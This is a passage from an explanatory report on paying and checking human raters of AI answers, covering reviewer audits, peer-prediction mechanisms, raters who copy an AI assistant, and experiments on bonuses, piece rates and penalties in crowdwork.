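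However, such a reviewer would never see the eight misses, which are among the 84 items the rater passed. To penalize misses, the employer must also have someone check some of the passed items from scratch. A random check of 14% of them, the median share of tasks that OpenAI's reviewers checked, would cover about 12 items and reveal one miss on average.

Raters can exploit a lenient reviewer. If the reviewer accepts a share *a* of false alarms, inventing a flaw earns *aB* − (1 − *a*)*F* on average. With a bonus *B* of $2 and a penalty *F* of $1, this is profitable once the reviewer accepts more than a third of false alarms. A rater could then earn more by writing convincing reports than by checking. A rater and a reviewer who know each other could also agree that the reviewer will approve everything and split the money.

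Reviewers also have to be checked, since they face much the same temptation as raters. When 75% of reports are real, a reviewer who approves every report without reading it is right three times out of four. As raters become more accurate, bad reports become rarer and reviewers have less reason to look for them, so reviewers face the verifier's dilemma too. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with using experts to monitor raters. If a company can afford to have experts check a large part of the work, it could hire them to do the rating instead, but it would then have to work out how to assess the experts.

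They also estimate how much checking this takes when raters state which of two AI answers they prefer. On three of the four datasets, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 of a rater's choices to tell fairly reliably whether the rater was careful. Most of the comparisons in these datasets were close, and careful people often disagreed about them, so disagreeing with the expert was weak evidence of carelessness. On the fourth dataset, where the preferences were clearer, far fewer checks were enough. Flaws that a test can settle should also need fewer checks.

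For close comparisons, Liu and colleagues propose using raters as their own second reviewers. The employer shows some items twice and counts how often the two answers match. In their model, a rater works carefully on a share *η* of items and guesses on the rest, and a careful rater changes their mind with probability *δ*/2. The answers match with probability

½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2.

With *δ* at 2%, a rater who is always careful matches 99% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of items matches 89% of the time. If careful raters agreed with an expert on only 65% of close comparisons, the same amount of guessing would lower agreement to 62%, a drop that is much harder to detect.

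Asking a rater the same question again is cheap and avoids having to decide who is right, but it measures only consistency, so it cannot confirm a flaw. The method works in the model because careless raters there answer at random. A rater who looks for flaws can be careless and still perfectly consistent, by reporting "no flaw" every time or by copying the same AI critique twice.

The chain of reviewers has to end with somebody the employer trusts, but that person need not check everything. If reviewers check a tenth of 1,000 items and a senior expert checks a tenth of the reviews, the expert has only ten to do. The payments have to compensate for the low chance of a check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme in which the employer obtains a trusted judgement with probability *p* and pays the rater for agreeing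 with it. Otherwise the rater receives a flat sum. Careful work is the best choice whatever other raters do, provided that

*p* × (average pay in a check if careful − average pay in a check if careless) > *c*.

If 20% of items are flawed, a rater who passes everything unread agrees with the expert 80% of the time. If agreement pays $5, a rater who always judges correctly earns $1 more per checked item. When *c* is 50 cents, the employer therefore has to check more than half of the items to make careful reading worthwhile. If the employer checks only 14% of them, agreement would have to pay about $18. Students grading one another's work in a large class used a system like this for three years, and Gao and colleagues report that it worked well.

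An appeal lets a rater ask for another opinion when a reviewer rejects a report. This protects raters from careless reviewers, and a reviewer who expects appeals has more reason to read properly. But appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because a rater whose false alarm earned a reward will not complain. If appealing is free, raters also have reason to gamble by contesting every rejection. A deposit discourages this. Suppose a successful appeal earns the $2 reward and cancels the $1 fine, while a failed one loses a $1 deposit. Appealing then pays only if the chance of success is above 25%.

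### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters by comparing their reports with one another, so it doesn't need trusted judgements. The simplest version gives two raters the same item and pays each $1 if their reports match. If both look carefully, they should often agree, because they are looking at the same thing.

This version fails badly when flaws are rare. Suppose two raters, like the one in the earlier table, each find 60% of flaws and raise false alarms on 5% of sound items. If 20% of items are flawed and the raters' mistakes are independent, their reports match 83% of the time. If both always report "no flaw", their reports match 100% of the time and neither has to read anything. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither rater can gain by changing strategy alone and the reports contain no information. Even with an honest partner, a rater does slightly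 better by always reporting "no flaw", which matches the partner's report on 84% of items.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fixed this problem for questions with two possible answers. Their mechanism pays raters only for agreeing more often than they would by chance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) identifies it as the first mechanism to score raters over several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give the following example, which fits rating.

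1. Rater 1 checks items A and B, and Rater 2 checks items B, C and D.
2. The employer compares their reports on the shared item, B. Each rater earns $1 if the reports match.
3. The employer then compares Rater 1's report on A with Rater 2's report on C or D, chosen at random. Each rater loses $1 if these match, although the items are different.

Suppose both raters report a flaw in B. Rater 1 reports no flaw in A, while Rater 2 reports no flaw in C but one in D. They earn $1 for agreeing on B and have a 50% chance of losing $1, so they make 50 cents on average. If both had reported a flaw in everything, they would have earned $1 and lost it for certain. Reporting "no flaw" on everything also earns nothing. The raters must not know which items the employer will use for which comparison.

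When both raters in the earlier example check honestly, each earns an average of

2*q*(1 − *q*)(*r* − *f*)²

for every $1 at stake on a shared item, where *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate. That comes to just under 10 cents at a prevalence of 20%. To cover a checking cost of 50 cents, the employer would have to put more than $5 at stake. At a prevalence of 5% the average falls to about 3 cents and the stake has to exceed $17. Peer prediction therefore doesn't escape the problem of rare flaws. It also requires at least two raters for each shared item, and a rater can lose money on an honest report.

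When a rating task has more than two possible answers, such as a severity score from one to five, paying only for exact matches between raters gives them a reason to merge neighbouring scores. For instance, they might report "one" whenever they think "one" or "two". Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 questions on which students in online courses had graded each other. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more than three. Their own mechanism, correlated agreement, counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Under this rule, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy without effort pays less. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings and names RLHF as a possible use.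 Its mechanism rewards raters for ordering pairs of items the same way as a randomly chosen peer, and the incentive to be honest also holds for risk-averse raters.

These guarantees assume that raters can observe only what the employer wants to know about an item. Gao and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because students grading essays, for example, could agree by judging length or grammatical mistakes, which takes hardly any effort. They prove that no mechanism that relies only on raters' reports, without advance information about how their impressions are distributed, can guarantee that honesty pays best. When careful reading takes effort, there are always some situations in which every rater is better off if all of them use the easy signal. In some experiments with real people, participants reported honestly, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

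Gao and colleagues also compared two ways to use a limited number of trusted checks. One scores unchecked items by peer prediction, and the other pays a flat sum for them. Under fairly mild assumptions, they found that all the peer prediction mechanisms they examined needed at least as many trusted checks as the flat sum did, even though peer prediction uses more information. Peer prediction rewards raters for following the group, so if everyone else is using the easy signal, a trusted check has to outweigh the reward for going along with them, which a flat sum doesn't create.

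### When raters share an AI assistant

An AI assistant's answer is an easy signal that lets raters agree without looking for flaws, and it works much better than the length of an essay. Two raters who paste the same item into the same model will often get the same answer, so their reports agree on the model's mistakes as readily as on real flaws. Their answers also vary from item to item, unlike those of raters who always report "no flaw", so Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction for chance agreement does not catch them.

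The table compares a rater's average earnings in the running example, with $1 at stake. The AI is as accurate as a careful rater, makes independent mistakes, and gives everyone the same answer. The last column adjusts for the AI's answers, as explained below.

| What the two raters do | Pay for matching | Pay for matching more than chance | Pay for matching, given the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
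| Both check | $0.83 | $0.10 | $0.06 |
| Both report "no flaw" every time | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Both copy the AI | $1.00 | $0.27 | $0 |
| One checks, the other copies the AI | $0.83 | $0.10 | $0 |

Under the multi-task mechanism, two raters who copy the AI earn nearly three times as much as two who check, and they save the effort of checking. Copying would be tempting even if everyone else were honest, because the AI is as accurate as a careful rater, so a lone copier earns the same 10 cents.

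Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a repair in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The employer also asks an AI model to rate the items and groups them by its answer. Both of the mechanism's comparisons then use items from the same group. Two raters who copied the AI will have reported a flaw in every item it flagged, so they match on different items as often as on the same item, and their score is zero. Careful raters still earn something, because some of the AI's flags are wrong and some of the items it passed have flaws. In the example they earn about 6 cents, 2 from sorting good flags from bad and 4 from the items that the AI passed. The mechanism therefore pays for what raters add to the AI's answer, which is what an employer who already has the AI would want.

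But the payment shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI found 90% of flaws and raised false alarms on only 2% of sound items, the careful rater's 6 cents would fall to about 2 cents. The employer would then have to put $24 at stake to cover a 50-cent check, up from about $8.

In practice, an AI model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the employer may not know which model raters are using. Zhang and colleagues examined this using labels from five models and from people who had labelled offensive comments or compared AI answers. When the employer and the copiers used the same model, the adjustment removed much, but not all, of the copiers' extra agreement. Two people's labels still had more in common with each other than with the model's, so honest work remained the better choice. When the copiers used a different model from the employer, much more of the extra agreement often remained.

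The researchers then replaced some human raters with simulated cheats and tested whether the scores could identify them. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and others usually gave the most common answer. On the comparisons of AI answers, a randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time under the adjusted mechanism and 70% of the time under ordinary correlated agreement. On offensive comments, the advantage was only one or two percentage points. AI answers for half the items were usually enough for the adjusted mechanism to beat the ordinary one.

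These results are encouraging but limited. The cheats were simulated and nobody was paid by the score, so the experiment tested detection, not how people respond to the incentive. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, is far behind the assistants raters can now use. The method also assumes that people remain the better judges, which is easier to defend for personal preferences than for bugs in code.

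The repair is also designed for raters who either do the work or copy the AI. Zhang and colleagues show that raters can sometimes earn more by doing both and combining the answers, for example by reporting a flaw whenever either they or the AI found one. Zhang and colleagues think people who cheat to save effort are unlikely to do this, but it is natural for a rater whose employer supplies the AI's critique. They expect that detecting such strategies may require many trusted checks.

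## Experiments on bonuses for finding errors

Several experiments have used deliberately planted flaws to test whether bonuses make people find more errors. Fewer have also counted false alarms, so it is often unclear whether people looked harder or just reported more suspected errors.

### Typos and picture puzzles

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 common spelling mistakes. For each typo they found, workers gave the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. All workers were paid a base of 50 cents. Some received nothing more, some received an extra $1 regardless of what they found, and some received the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the typos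 that other workers had found.

With either kind of extra pay, workers found an average of 1.3 more typos than those on base pay alone. The conditional bonus cost about 36 cents for each additional typo found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional payment, because only about half of the workers earned it.

The unconditional payment improved the work partly because it gave workers more to lose. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, in which case the worker earns nothing and their approval rating falls. Ho and colleagues promised some workers that they would be paid if they found just one typo. Among workers who weren't offered a conditional bonus, those with this promise found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. The promise made no significant difference when workers could earn the conditional bonus.

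The bonus had to be large enough to be worth the extra effort. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and raising it from 50 cents to $1 helped only slightly. Over the whole range, an extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found.

The quality threshold mattered less. Workers found 1.2 more typos than the control group when the bonus required finding 75% of the typos others had found, and 1.1 more when it required 25%, although the second difference was not quite statistically significant. A 100% threshold brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. The wording of the target had a larger effect. Workers told they needed "25%" found 1.9 more typos than workers told they needed "at least 5", although 5 is 25% of the 20 typos in the text. Workers did not know how many typos there were, so those told "25%" may have thought they needed more than five.

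To explain these results, Ho and colleagues propose a model in which workers guess how good their work must be to earn each payment. Suppose that doing the job well instead of badly costs a worker Δ*c* in extra effort, raises their perceived chance of earning the base pay *w* by Δ*a*, and raises their perceived chance of earning the bonus *b* by Δ*s*. The bonus changes the worker's choice only if

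*w*Δ*a* < Δ*c* < *w*Δ*a* + *b*Δ*s*.

If the effort costs less than the left side, the worker does a good job even without the bonus. If it costs more than the right side, the bonus is too small. Suppose a worker is paid 50 cents and thinks that good work would raise the chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points and the chance of a bonus by 50. A $1 bonus persuades this worker if the extra effort costs them the equivalent of 7.5 to 57.5 cents. A 5-cent bonus works only if the effort costs them 7.5 to 10 cents, which is true of far fewer people.

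The proofreading results count only the real typos that workers found, and the bonus rule had no deduction for flagging correct words. Workers who flagged more of the words they doubted would therefore have looked like better proofreaders. This probably explains little of the gain, because most people recognise a common misspelling once they notice it. But the share of flagged words that were real typos is unknown.

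A second task did penalize false alarms. Workers judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Half the pairs were, and the other half had small differences. Workers offered a $1 bonus for getting 80% right did better than those paid a flat 50 cents or a flat $1.50, so the condition on the bonus helped here as well as the money. Calling an identical pair different counted as an error, as did missing a difference, but Ho and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately.

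Even a rise in total accuracy doesn't prove that people looked harder. The rater in the signal detection example finds 60% of flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of sound items. If half of all items were flawed, this rater would judge 77.5% of them correctly. With the more lenient cut-off, which gives 79% recall and 14% false alarms, the same rater would get 82.5% right without looking any harder. Some of the improvement on the image pairs could have happened this way, if workers had been too reluctant to report a difference.

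### Tasks where effort does not help

Bonuses did not raise accuracy on two other tasks in the same study. In one, 220 workers transcribed handwriting and could earn $1 for getting 90% of the words right. Workers without a bonus already averaged 95%, so there was little left to improve. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75% of the words right, but bonuses with thresholds of 80%, 85% and 90% made no improvement. These tasks have no false alarms in the usual sense, since every word is either right or wrong.

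Ho and colleagues think the difference is whether a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. They used time as a rough measure of effort. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found and 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly, but time had no significant relation to accuracy in either transcription task. For example, a worker who cannot make out a word in a strong accent may still not understand it after hearing it five times.

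The comparison is only a correlation across four tasks, and people who take longer may also be more conscientious or more skilled. Still, an employer can make a similar comparison before introducing a bonus, by running a small pilot at flat pay and checking whether the people who spend longer do better work. For the /safedir function, a bonus might persuade a rater who knows about symbolic links to test one, but it would do little to help a rater who has never heard of them.

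### How large the bonus should be

*Estimating Effects of Incentive Contracts in Online Labor Platforms* (Kaynar and Siddiq, 2022) used a similar task to work out which combination of base pay and bonus would produce the most accurate proofreading. Kaynar and Siddiq recruited 500 Mechanical Turk workers, half in the United States and half in India, and inserted 10 typos into a 500-word newspaper excerpt. Workers earned a base payment for finding at least 25% of the typos and a bonus for finding at least 75%. A computer drew both amounts at random for each worker, from 10 cents to $1. In the end, 346 people submitted work, and many scored zero, some perhaps because they used the wrong format.

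The researchers then fitted a model in which each worker picks the level of effort that brings the most money after subtracting its cost. Their chosen version had three levels of effort, costing 0, 10 and 20 cents. Even at the highest level, a worker in the United States had a 37% chance of reaching the bonus, compared with 20% at the lowest. In India, the chances were 23% and 9%.

When base pay is 10 cents, the model predicts that raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increases the share of American workers who reach the 75% mark from 21% to 36%. When base pay is $1, the same raise increases the share only from 34% to 37%. These figures are the model's predictions, although UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* presents them as experimental findings. The levelling off is partly built into the model, which caps effort at the third level.

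Kaynar and Siddiq next used the model to find the contract that would get the most workers past the 75% mark on a given average budget. They tested the recommended contracts on 600 new workers, 100 per contract.

| Workers | Average budget | Recommended base | Recommended bonus | Submissions | Reached the 75% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.25 | $0.16 | $0.42 | 20 | 5 |
| United States | $0.50 | $0.23 | $0.47 | 52 | 17 |
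| United States | $0.75 | $0.41 | $0.78 | 39 | 14 |
| India | $0.25 | $0.11 | $0.31 | 73 | 9 |
| India | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.42 | 79 | 10 |
| India | $0.75 | $0.58 | $0.77 | 71 | 8 |

All six results fell within the model's predicted ranges, but those ranges were wide. The follow-up did not include an ordinary contract, so it does not show how much better the recommended contracts were. Across the contracts it covered, the model predicted that raising average pay from 10 cents to $1 would move only another 8 to 12 workers in 100 past the mark. Most of the benefit came by about 30 cents in the United States and 60 cents in India. In the follow-up, tripling the budget in India made no visible difference.

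Workers saw their pay before deciding whether to do the task, so higher pay may also have changed who took part. Only 20 of the 100 Americans offered the lowest-paying contract submitted anything. The study scored workers by the share of typos they corrected and, like the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, did not count false reports.

Neither study paid a reward *B* for each confirmed flaw. With a threshold of 75%, a worker who has found eight of ten typos gains nothing by finding another, nor does a worker who has found three and sees no hope of reaching eight. A reward per flaw would keep both looking, but it would also pay for flaws they would have reported anyway.

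### Judging content

Raters of AI answers often have to make judgements that are less clear-cut than spelling. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared ways to motivate online workers who were analysing content. Most had weak effects on accuracy. The exceptions combined money with a reason to think about how other workers would answer. According to Ho and colleagues, four of the study's 14 schemes tied pay to performance, and of those, only the one that penalized workers for disagreeing with others differed significantly from the control group.

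This gives some support to paying for agreement, the idea behind peer prediction. The weak results for the other schemes are less informative, because the performance bonuses were just 3 cents on top of 30 cents of base pay. The study measured overall accuracy, which does not separate false alarms from misses. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States whatever the incentive, and Kaynar and Siddiq found a similar gap. In their model, Indian workers paid an average of $1 did about as well as American workers paid 10 cents. For tasks like these, an employer may gain more from choosing suitable raters than from paying a larger bonus.

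*How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* (Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues, 2024) tested a more generous bonus in a much larger study of 3,999 people in Britain. Each participant saw one science-themed Facebook post and rated how scientifically valid it was. Five of the ten posts used were valid. The researchers converted the ratings to an accuracy score from 1 to 6, on which random answers would average 3.5.

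People with no incentive averaged 3.87 points. Those who read that their answers would help later participants averaged 3.95, which was not a significant improvement. Those who read that about 7 in 10 earlier participants had answered correctly averaged 4.01. A bonus that doubled the participation fee for a correct answer raised the average to 4.22. The bonus nearly doubled the margin over random answers, from 0.37 to 0.72 points, but accuracy was still modest.

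The bonus also raised, by 4 percentage points, the share of people who said they had looked up the claim on other websites or compared several search results. The other two incentives had no significant effect on this share. Even with a bonus available, 85% of people did no such searching. People who searched scored 0.54 points higher. If searching caused that whole difference, 4 more searchers per 100 people would raise the average by only about 0.02 points, and the total gain was 0.35. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as reading the post more carefully.

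The study does not separately report how often people rejected valid posts, but rejecting a valid post lowered a person's score. People who just became more suspicious of everything would have done better on the invalid posts and worse on the valid ones. The bonus is therefore less likely to have only encouraged more negative verdicts, although greater suspicion could still have raised the average score if people had been too trusting at first.

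### Rewards for rare targets

Every article in the typo experiments contained errors, and half of the image pairs and posts were wrong. Flaws can be much rarer in real work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. For two decades, psychologists have studied how people search for rare targets, often using simulated X-rays of luggage.

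In the best-known experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in artificial baggage images. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Professionals are affected too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

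False alarms usually fall at the same time. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looking for rare targets became less willing to report one, gave up sooner and looked directly at fewer objects. Signal detection theory predicts that people will be less willing to report rare targets. Looking at fewer objects is a separate problem, because people can't report a weapon they never saw. A reward for hits might correct either problem.

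In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a target appeared in a cluttered scene and the payments for finding or missing it. People detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, but higher rewards restored the detection rate. A model that assumes people maximise their expected reward predicted their behaviour accurately. The published summary gives no false-alarm rates, so the higher rewards may only have made people more willing to report a target.

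Later results are less encouraging. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites two other studies whose findings contradict those of Navalpakkam and colleagues. In the paper's own experiments, people searched screens of eight items for any of three household objects, such as a kettle or a helmet. Half of the screens contained one of the three. When a target was present, it was one object 70% of the time, another 20% and the third 10%. In one experiment, a correct answer within a second earned 1 point for the most common object, 2 for the second most common and 7 for the rarest. In another, with different participants, every correct answer earned 2 points. Points bought tickets in a lottery with three £25 prizes.

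People missed the rarest object most often in both experiments, but the gap was smaller when finding it earned more. Under equal rewards, the estimated odds of missing the rarest object were about seven times the odds of missing the most common one. Under unequal rewards, the ratio was about four. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and one of the two tests they report for it was not statistically significant.

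The verifier's dilemma implies that rewards must grow in proportion to the rarity of flaws. In this experiment, the rarest object appeared one-seventh as often as the most common one and earned seven times as much, so both were worth the same on average. This reward scheme reduced the difference in how often people missed the two objects but did not eliminate it. People may have trouble keeping a rare object in mind even when finding it pays well, although a small chance of winning £25 is also a weak incentive.

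Hadjipanayi and colleagues plotted false alarms but tested the effect of rewards only on misses and response times. Participants also earned points for correctly reporting that no target was present, so they had no reason to report a target every time. In a further experiment, all three objects were equally common and the rewards were again 1, 2 and 7 points. People missed the 7-point object least often and the 1-point object most often. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning that pay directs attention, and some of the improvement on the 7-point object may have come from missing the others more often.

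### Pressure about misses and planted targets

Kunar and colleagues counted both misses and false alarms and got a clearer result, though they used false feedback instead of money. They showed 60 untrained people 500 mammograms, 20 of which (4%) contained a cancerous mass. After each block of images, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. The feedback had made them more willing to report a cancer, but their ability to tell images with cancer from those without (*d′*) did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

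False feedback about both misses and false alarms did not help either, as misses stayed the same and false alarms rose. An earlier study by Schwark and colleagues combined false feedback about misses with points for correct answers and deductions for wrong ones. According to Kunar and colleagues, misses fell and false alarms again rose, but the design does not separate the effect of the points from that of the feedback.

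Planting extra targets has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was adding bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. This also increased false alarms, as the earlier calculation for seeded flaws predicts.

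Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead planted known targets throughout the search and gave feedback after each. People looked for a rare letter among similar ones. The planted targets reduced misses without changing how readily people reported a target or how many items they inspected. Eye tracking suggested that they directed people's attention towards the features of the planted letters. When there were two rare letters to find, the benefit depended on how often each had been planted. A rater who practises on inserted typos may therefore get better at finding typos but not security holes.

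### When bonuses improved detection

Bonuses improved detection when extra effort led to better work and the payment was large enough to justify that effort. Proofreaders found more real typos under these conditions, but it is unknown how many more false reports they made. The evidence that people judged better, instead of just reporting more, is stronger for the image pairs and the science posts, because false alarms counted against the bonus in those tasks. Bonuses of a few cents had little effect, and even $1 did not help people understand a difficult accent.

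None of these experiments isolates a bonus that increased reports without making raters better at recognising flaws. The mammogram study comes closest, since people under pressure to avoid misses reported more but didn't tell the images apart any better. A penalty for misses with no fine for false alarms puts similar pressure on raters. If flaws are rare and hard to recognise, an employer who uses such a penalty should expect at least some of the extra flaws found to come with extra false alarms.

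## Experiments on per-item pay, hourly pay, penalties and honesty

Bonuses are added to base pay, which creates its own incentives. Raters can earn more by rushing if they are paid per item, or by stretching the work out if they are paid hourly. Employers can try to discourage either habit with penalties, but raters can avoid those by hiding what they did as well as by being careful.

### Paying by the item or by the hour

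The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States, which paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes John Barlow, who ran the company, on the problem with hourly pay. He wanted to know what installers did with the rest of their eight paid hours if they spent only two and a half installing windshields.

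Safelite then moved its installers to a piece rate averaging $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) analysed the records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. After adjusting for seasons and other changes over time, it found that output per worker was 36% higher under the piece rate. The same person installed about 20% more after the switch, and the rest of the gain came from changes in who worked there, because the piece rate made fast installers more likely to stay relative to slow ones. (Both percentages are log differences. The exact increases are about 43% and 22%, and the version published in 2000 gives the larger one as 44%.) The gain grew over an installer's first year on the piece rate, so it was not just a reaction to novelty.

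Mistakes in fitting windshields are easier to discover than mistakes in rating. A badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and Safelite knew who had fitted it. That installer had to pay for the new glass and fit it unpaid. Under another arrangement, a randomly chosen colleague did the repair unpaid, so careless installers had to face their workmates. Safelite was in effect charging a penalty *M* for defects, with almost no extra inspection. If a rater overlooks the symbolic link in the /safedir example, both the rater and the employer may never find out.

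*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, describes an experiment with a task more like rating, in which workers on Mechanical Turk searched for planets. They looked at graphs of stars' brightness and drew a box around any dip that might be a planet passing in front of the star. The researchers had planted simulated dips in a quarter of the graphs, so they could count misses as well as false alarms. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid by the graph, by the minute or for each box they drew, whether or not their answers were right.

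| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall | Time inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 10% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 15% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 10% |

Both temptations affected workers, but neither had an extreme effect. Workers paid by the graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Workers paid by the minute were idle more often, and even excluding idle time, they spent about 50% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph. The software limited how much workers could stretch their time by ending a session after three minutes of inactivity. It also made everyone spend at least five seconds on each graph. Unpaid volunteers had searched the same graphs earlier, with a slightly different interface, and found 51.8% of the dips with a precision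 of 65.6%.

Paying by the minute cost about 4.6 cents a graph, 40% more than paying by the graph, and raised recall by 4 percentage points and precision by 5. An employer could have spent the extra money on having a second worker check 40% of the graphs. If the two workers' misses were independent, this would have raised recall to about 55%, more than paying by the minute did. But both workers would probably miss faint dips, and the second would add false alarms, so it is unclear which is the better use of the money.

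Mason and Watts (2009) varied the fixed payment per task in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, workers completed more tasks when each one paid more, but the quality did not improve. Mason and Watts suggested an anchoring effect, in which workers take the price on offer as a guide to what the work is worth, so someone offered 10 cents feels no more generously treated than someone offered 1 cent and has no reason to try harder. The method of payment mattered more than the amount, and workers put in more effort when they were paid only after completing a whole bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each one.

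### When some items take much longer than others

A flat price per item works worst when some items take more work than others. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs that contained between 1 and 14 faces. The standard scheme paid 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more. Accuracy and recall fell steadily as the number of faces rose. Raters of AI answers face the same problem, since they learn how many flaws an answer has only by finding them.

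Paying workers according to the effort each photograph required made the results worse. The researchers scored each face by how well the worker's box overlapped the correct one, with zero for a missed face. The average score was 73.7 under the standard scheme. It was 69.1 when the price of each photograph was exactly 4 cents per face, and workers chose the crowded, better-paid photographs first. A third group saw a price of 4 cents per photograph and earned a bonus afterwards that brought their pay to 4 cents for every face they had boxed correctly. Their average score was 59.5.

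That last scheme, which failed, is close to a reward *B* for each confirmed flaw. Hettiachchi and colleagues blame the low advertised price, because workers may not put in extra effort for a stranger who only promises to pay later. If this is right, rewards per flaw need a decent base payment and an employer whom raters trust. The evidence is not strong. Each scheme used a different pool of workers, and the standard one had only 24. Workers also chose how many photographs to do, so a few people may account for much of a group's score. The score also leaves out boxes drawn where there was no face.

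Feedback did help. Some photographs were "visible gold", golden questions that showed workers the correct boxes and their own score as soon as they submitted an answer. When about one photograph in five was visible gold, the average score rose to 75.5. Unlike the pay schemes, feedback also taught workers what the employer wanted.

When a client pays by the hour because some items take longer than others, the raters may still not benefit. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that a vendor can charge its client by the hour and still set quotas for each worker, so the work is hurried even though the client paid for unhurried work. Conversely, fixed payments can be partly hourly. According to *The Wizard of Incentive* (Macsim, 2026), the recruitment website Prolific enforces a minimum rate of pay based on how long a task should take. To learn what incentive raters face, an employer should therefore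 ask whether they are paid for the extra time when a hard item takes twice as long.

### Warnings, fines and rejected work

Hettiachchi and colleagues also compared a penalty with a reward. One group read that they would lose access to future tasks if they scored too low on the visible gold photographs. Another group could earn a bonus of half their normal pay for staying above a set accuracy. The first group scored 75.5 and the second 74.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning cost nothing and worked about as well as the 50% bonus, at least over a short job in which the researchers never carried out the threat.

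They then combined the two in a final version that paid bonuses at two levels of accuracy, showed workers their running score, tested workers more often if they slipped, and blocked those who kept failing. The average score rose to 79.3, with most of the improvement on the most crowded photographs. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much of the gain the penalties caused. Many workers also left after a few photographs once they encountered visible gold, so some of the gain may have come from losing weak workers, as happened at Safelite.

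Fining people for disagreeing with other raters had a moderate effect. In the content-analysis study by Shaw, Horton and Chen, it added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The study's other successful scheme, Bayesian Truth Serum, involved no fine. It asks people to predict how others will answer and favours answers that prove more common than predicted. When flaws are rare, a fine for disagreement also penalises a rater who is the only one to notice a flaw, such as a startswith() check that accepts /safedir_private.

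The usual penalty in online work is rejection. The proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues suggested that the threat of rejection raises effort, but the threat also affects who stays. When Mao and colleagues asked their planet hunters why they had stopped, many said they were worried about the quality of their work. One would have continued but did not want the job rejected over a misunderstanding. Others did a little work to see whether an unfamiliar employer would approve it.

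These workers stopped early even though the experiment had no penalty for mistakes. On a hard task, people who realise they might be wrong have more reason to leave than people who are careless or overconfident. An employer who rejects work for missed flaws could therefore lose some of the raters it most wants to keep. The experiment did not compare the accuracy of workers who left because they were worried with that of workers who stayed, so this is only a plausible risk.

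### How much people exaggerate

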